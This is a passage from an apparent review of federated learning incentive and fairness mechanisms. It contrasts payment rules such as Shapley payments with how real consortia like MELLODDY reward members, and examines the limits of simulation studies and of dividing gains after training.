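Finally, some of the properties conflict. As the comparison of payment rules showed, perfect reciprocity can reduce both a federation's welfare and its membership. Such conflicts explain why few mechanisms have every desirable property, but not why few papers examine the trade-off, since a conflict is a good reason to study two aims together. Alkarmi and colleagues, who did examine it, observe that fairness often reduces welfare and that researchers who design mechanisms for allocating resources have studied fairness less than welfare. They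 think it deserves more attention in federated learning, where clients supply something measurable and can reasonably ask whether they get back what they put in. Their study, the one by Murhekar and colleagues and the truthful mechanism by Sim and colleagues all date from 2025 or 2026, so such papers may also be scarce because the question is new.

### What real consortia give their members

Consortia of institutions seem to have largely managed without the payment rules proposed in the literature. In one prominent project, MELLODDY, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a joint model to predict how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. They used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

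All ten companies got better models, but the gains were modest. The federation closed 4% of the gap to a perfect model for one kind of prediction and 2% for another. A 4% improvement would have raised a company's score from 0.70 out of 1 to about 0.71. The range of compounds the models could reliably make predictions for grew more, by a median of 12%.

In MELLODDY, the data owners' reward was a better model. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, which describes the project's methods, presents the benefit to them as a larger training set and more accurate predictions, without risk to their data.

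*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes how Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform lets other companies use some of Lilly's machine-learning tools in exchange for letting Lilly train the models on their data. A separate initiative, FAITE, is running a pilot among five companies to test federated learning for drugs such as antibodies.

Consortia that share data directly hope for similar benefits. Members of the eTRANSAFE project, which shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, also decided to explore sharing raw toxicity data for training models. According to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, collaboration could produce models that cover more kinds of compound and predict more reliably. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine*, named after a consortium that pools data from government, industry and universities, also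 lists shared costs and lower risk as advantages of such partnerships.

Hospitals have had similar incentives. The 71 sites that trained the brain tumour model took part in the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, whose published result is the shared model and its accuracy. The German lung project's organisers recommended offering scientific credit and visibility as well as a better model.

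None of these accounts describes tying payments, fees or model quality to how much a member contributed. Consortium agreements are often confidential, so some may contain such terms, and academic studies may not report them. For example, Crowson and colleagues recorded the sites, data, algorithms and available code of their 13 federations, but not who paid for the work or what each hospital received.

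These examples give reason to ask, as Taik and colleagues do, what purpose further rewards serve if a better model already makes joining worthwhile. But existing consortia are a biased sample, because they include only institutions that accepted the terms. A bank or drug company that stayed out because its rivals would gain too much would not appear in these accounts.

MELLODDY also illustrates a problem with measuring contribution that simulations don't capture. The companies treat even the similarity between their own compounds and a partner's as sensitive information. A Shapley value depends on this similarity, so a company could infer from an unexpectedly low score that its rivals hold similar compounds. Drug companies might therefore reject contribution scores even if the scores were accurate and easy to compute.

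### What simulated clients cannot show

Researchers have tested nearly all the mechanisms on simulated clients. Of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness that Taik and colleagues reviewed, only five addressed a real application, and only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. In the blockchain review, 33 of the 40 systems included experiments, almost all of which classified examples from public datasets, most often the handwritten digits of MNIST or the photographs of CIFAR-10. The experiments differed so much that the review could not compare their results, even when they used the same data.

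Studies with simulated clients leave out one of the hardest questions about fairness, whether a client that contributes little is unable or unwilling to do more. A simulated client has few images because a researcher assigned it few. A real hospital may contribute little because it lacks staff or because it prefers to let others do the work, and the reason affects what it deserves. Taik and colleagues make a related criticism, that researchers model clients as if they all had the same resources and motivation.

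The costs are usually assumed too. The blockchain review lists computing, electricity, data collection and loss of privacy as typical costs, but not the coordination and governance that took most of the budget in the Nordic and Baltic hospital network. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), clients choose only whether to join or train alone. The cost of each choice comes from theoretical bounds on the model's performance, so joining costs less as more data enter the federation. The paper finds that the clients' equilibrium and the social optimum align, but its cost formula does not describe expenses such as a hospital's legal bills.

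The largest unknown is whether institutions would respond to the rewards at all. Simulated clients react to every change in a payment rule, but a hospital's payment might go into its general budget and never reach the radiologists who label the scans. Managers may also care more about publications or good relations with the other hospitals than about a small gain in accuracy. If so, a rule that pays for contributions could be fair without bringing in more data or the extra labelling that theory predicts under Shapley payments.

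A hospital network that runs several projects could test this by offering different terms in each and recording how many scans every hospital labels. The results from a dozen hospitals would be noisy, but they would be better evidence of how institutions behave than another simulation.

### Securing participation first and dividing the gains later

Treating fairness and incentives separately may be sensible. A federation could first ensure that everyone is willing to join, then decide how to share the gains. Tu and colleagues describe payoff sharing, in which the server divides the rewards once training is complete.

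This works well when the data already exist. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 300 and 100 labelled scans, the joint model was worth 0.80 to each, or 1.60 in total. Alone, the large hospital would have a model worth 0.75 and the small one a model worth 0.50. As long as each receives at least that much, they can divide the remaining 0.35 however they like. Shapley payments would leave them with 1.05 and 0.55, while an equal split of the 0.35 would leave them with 0.925 and 0.675. Both hospitals would stay in under either division, and the number of scans would not change because the scans are already labelled.

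MELLODDY is probably close to this case, since drug companies make such measurements for their own research whether or not they join a federation. A consortium like that can reasonably decide on membership first and discuss fairness afterwards.

The order fails when the hospitals have yet to label their scans, because how they expect the gains to be divided affects how many they label, and so how much data the federation has. The four identical hospitals in the earlier example label 400 scans in total if they expect to share the model without payments, and 2,063 if they expect Shapley payments.

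How payments are later divided also affects who joins. The hospital that added noise to protect its patients would stay out if it expected Shapley payments, unless it received an upfront payment to cover its shortfall. To set that payment, the server has to know what the hospital could achieve alone, and the hospital could get more by exaggerating this.

Postponing the division is risky for the largest contributors as well. Once a hospital's updates are part of the model, it cannot easily take them back, so the other members could offer it less than it expected. A hospital that foresees this may hold back its best data or insist on a binding rule before training starts. But a binding rule that rewards clients based on what they report can give them a reason to report more data than they have.

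Motivating participants and dividing rewards fairly cannot be separated when the model is the only reward. If hospitals have no money to exchange, they can divide only the quality of the model each one receives, and the prospect of a better model is also their reason to join and label scans. Deciding who deserves the better model therefore also changes what each hospital stands to gain by contributing.
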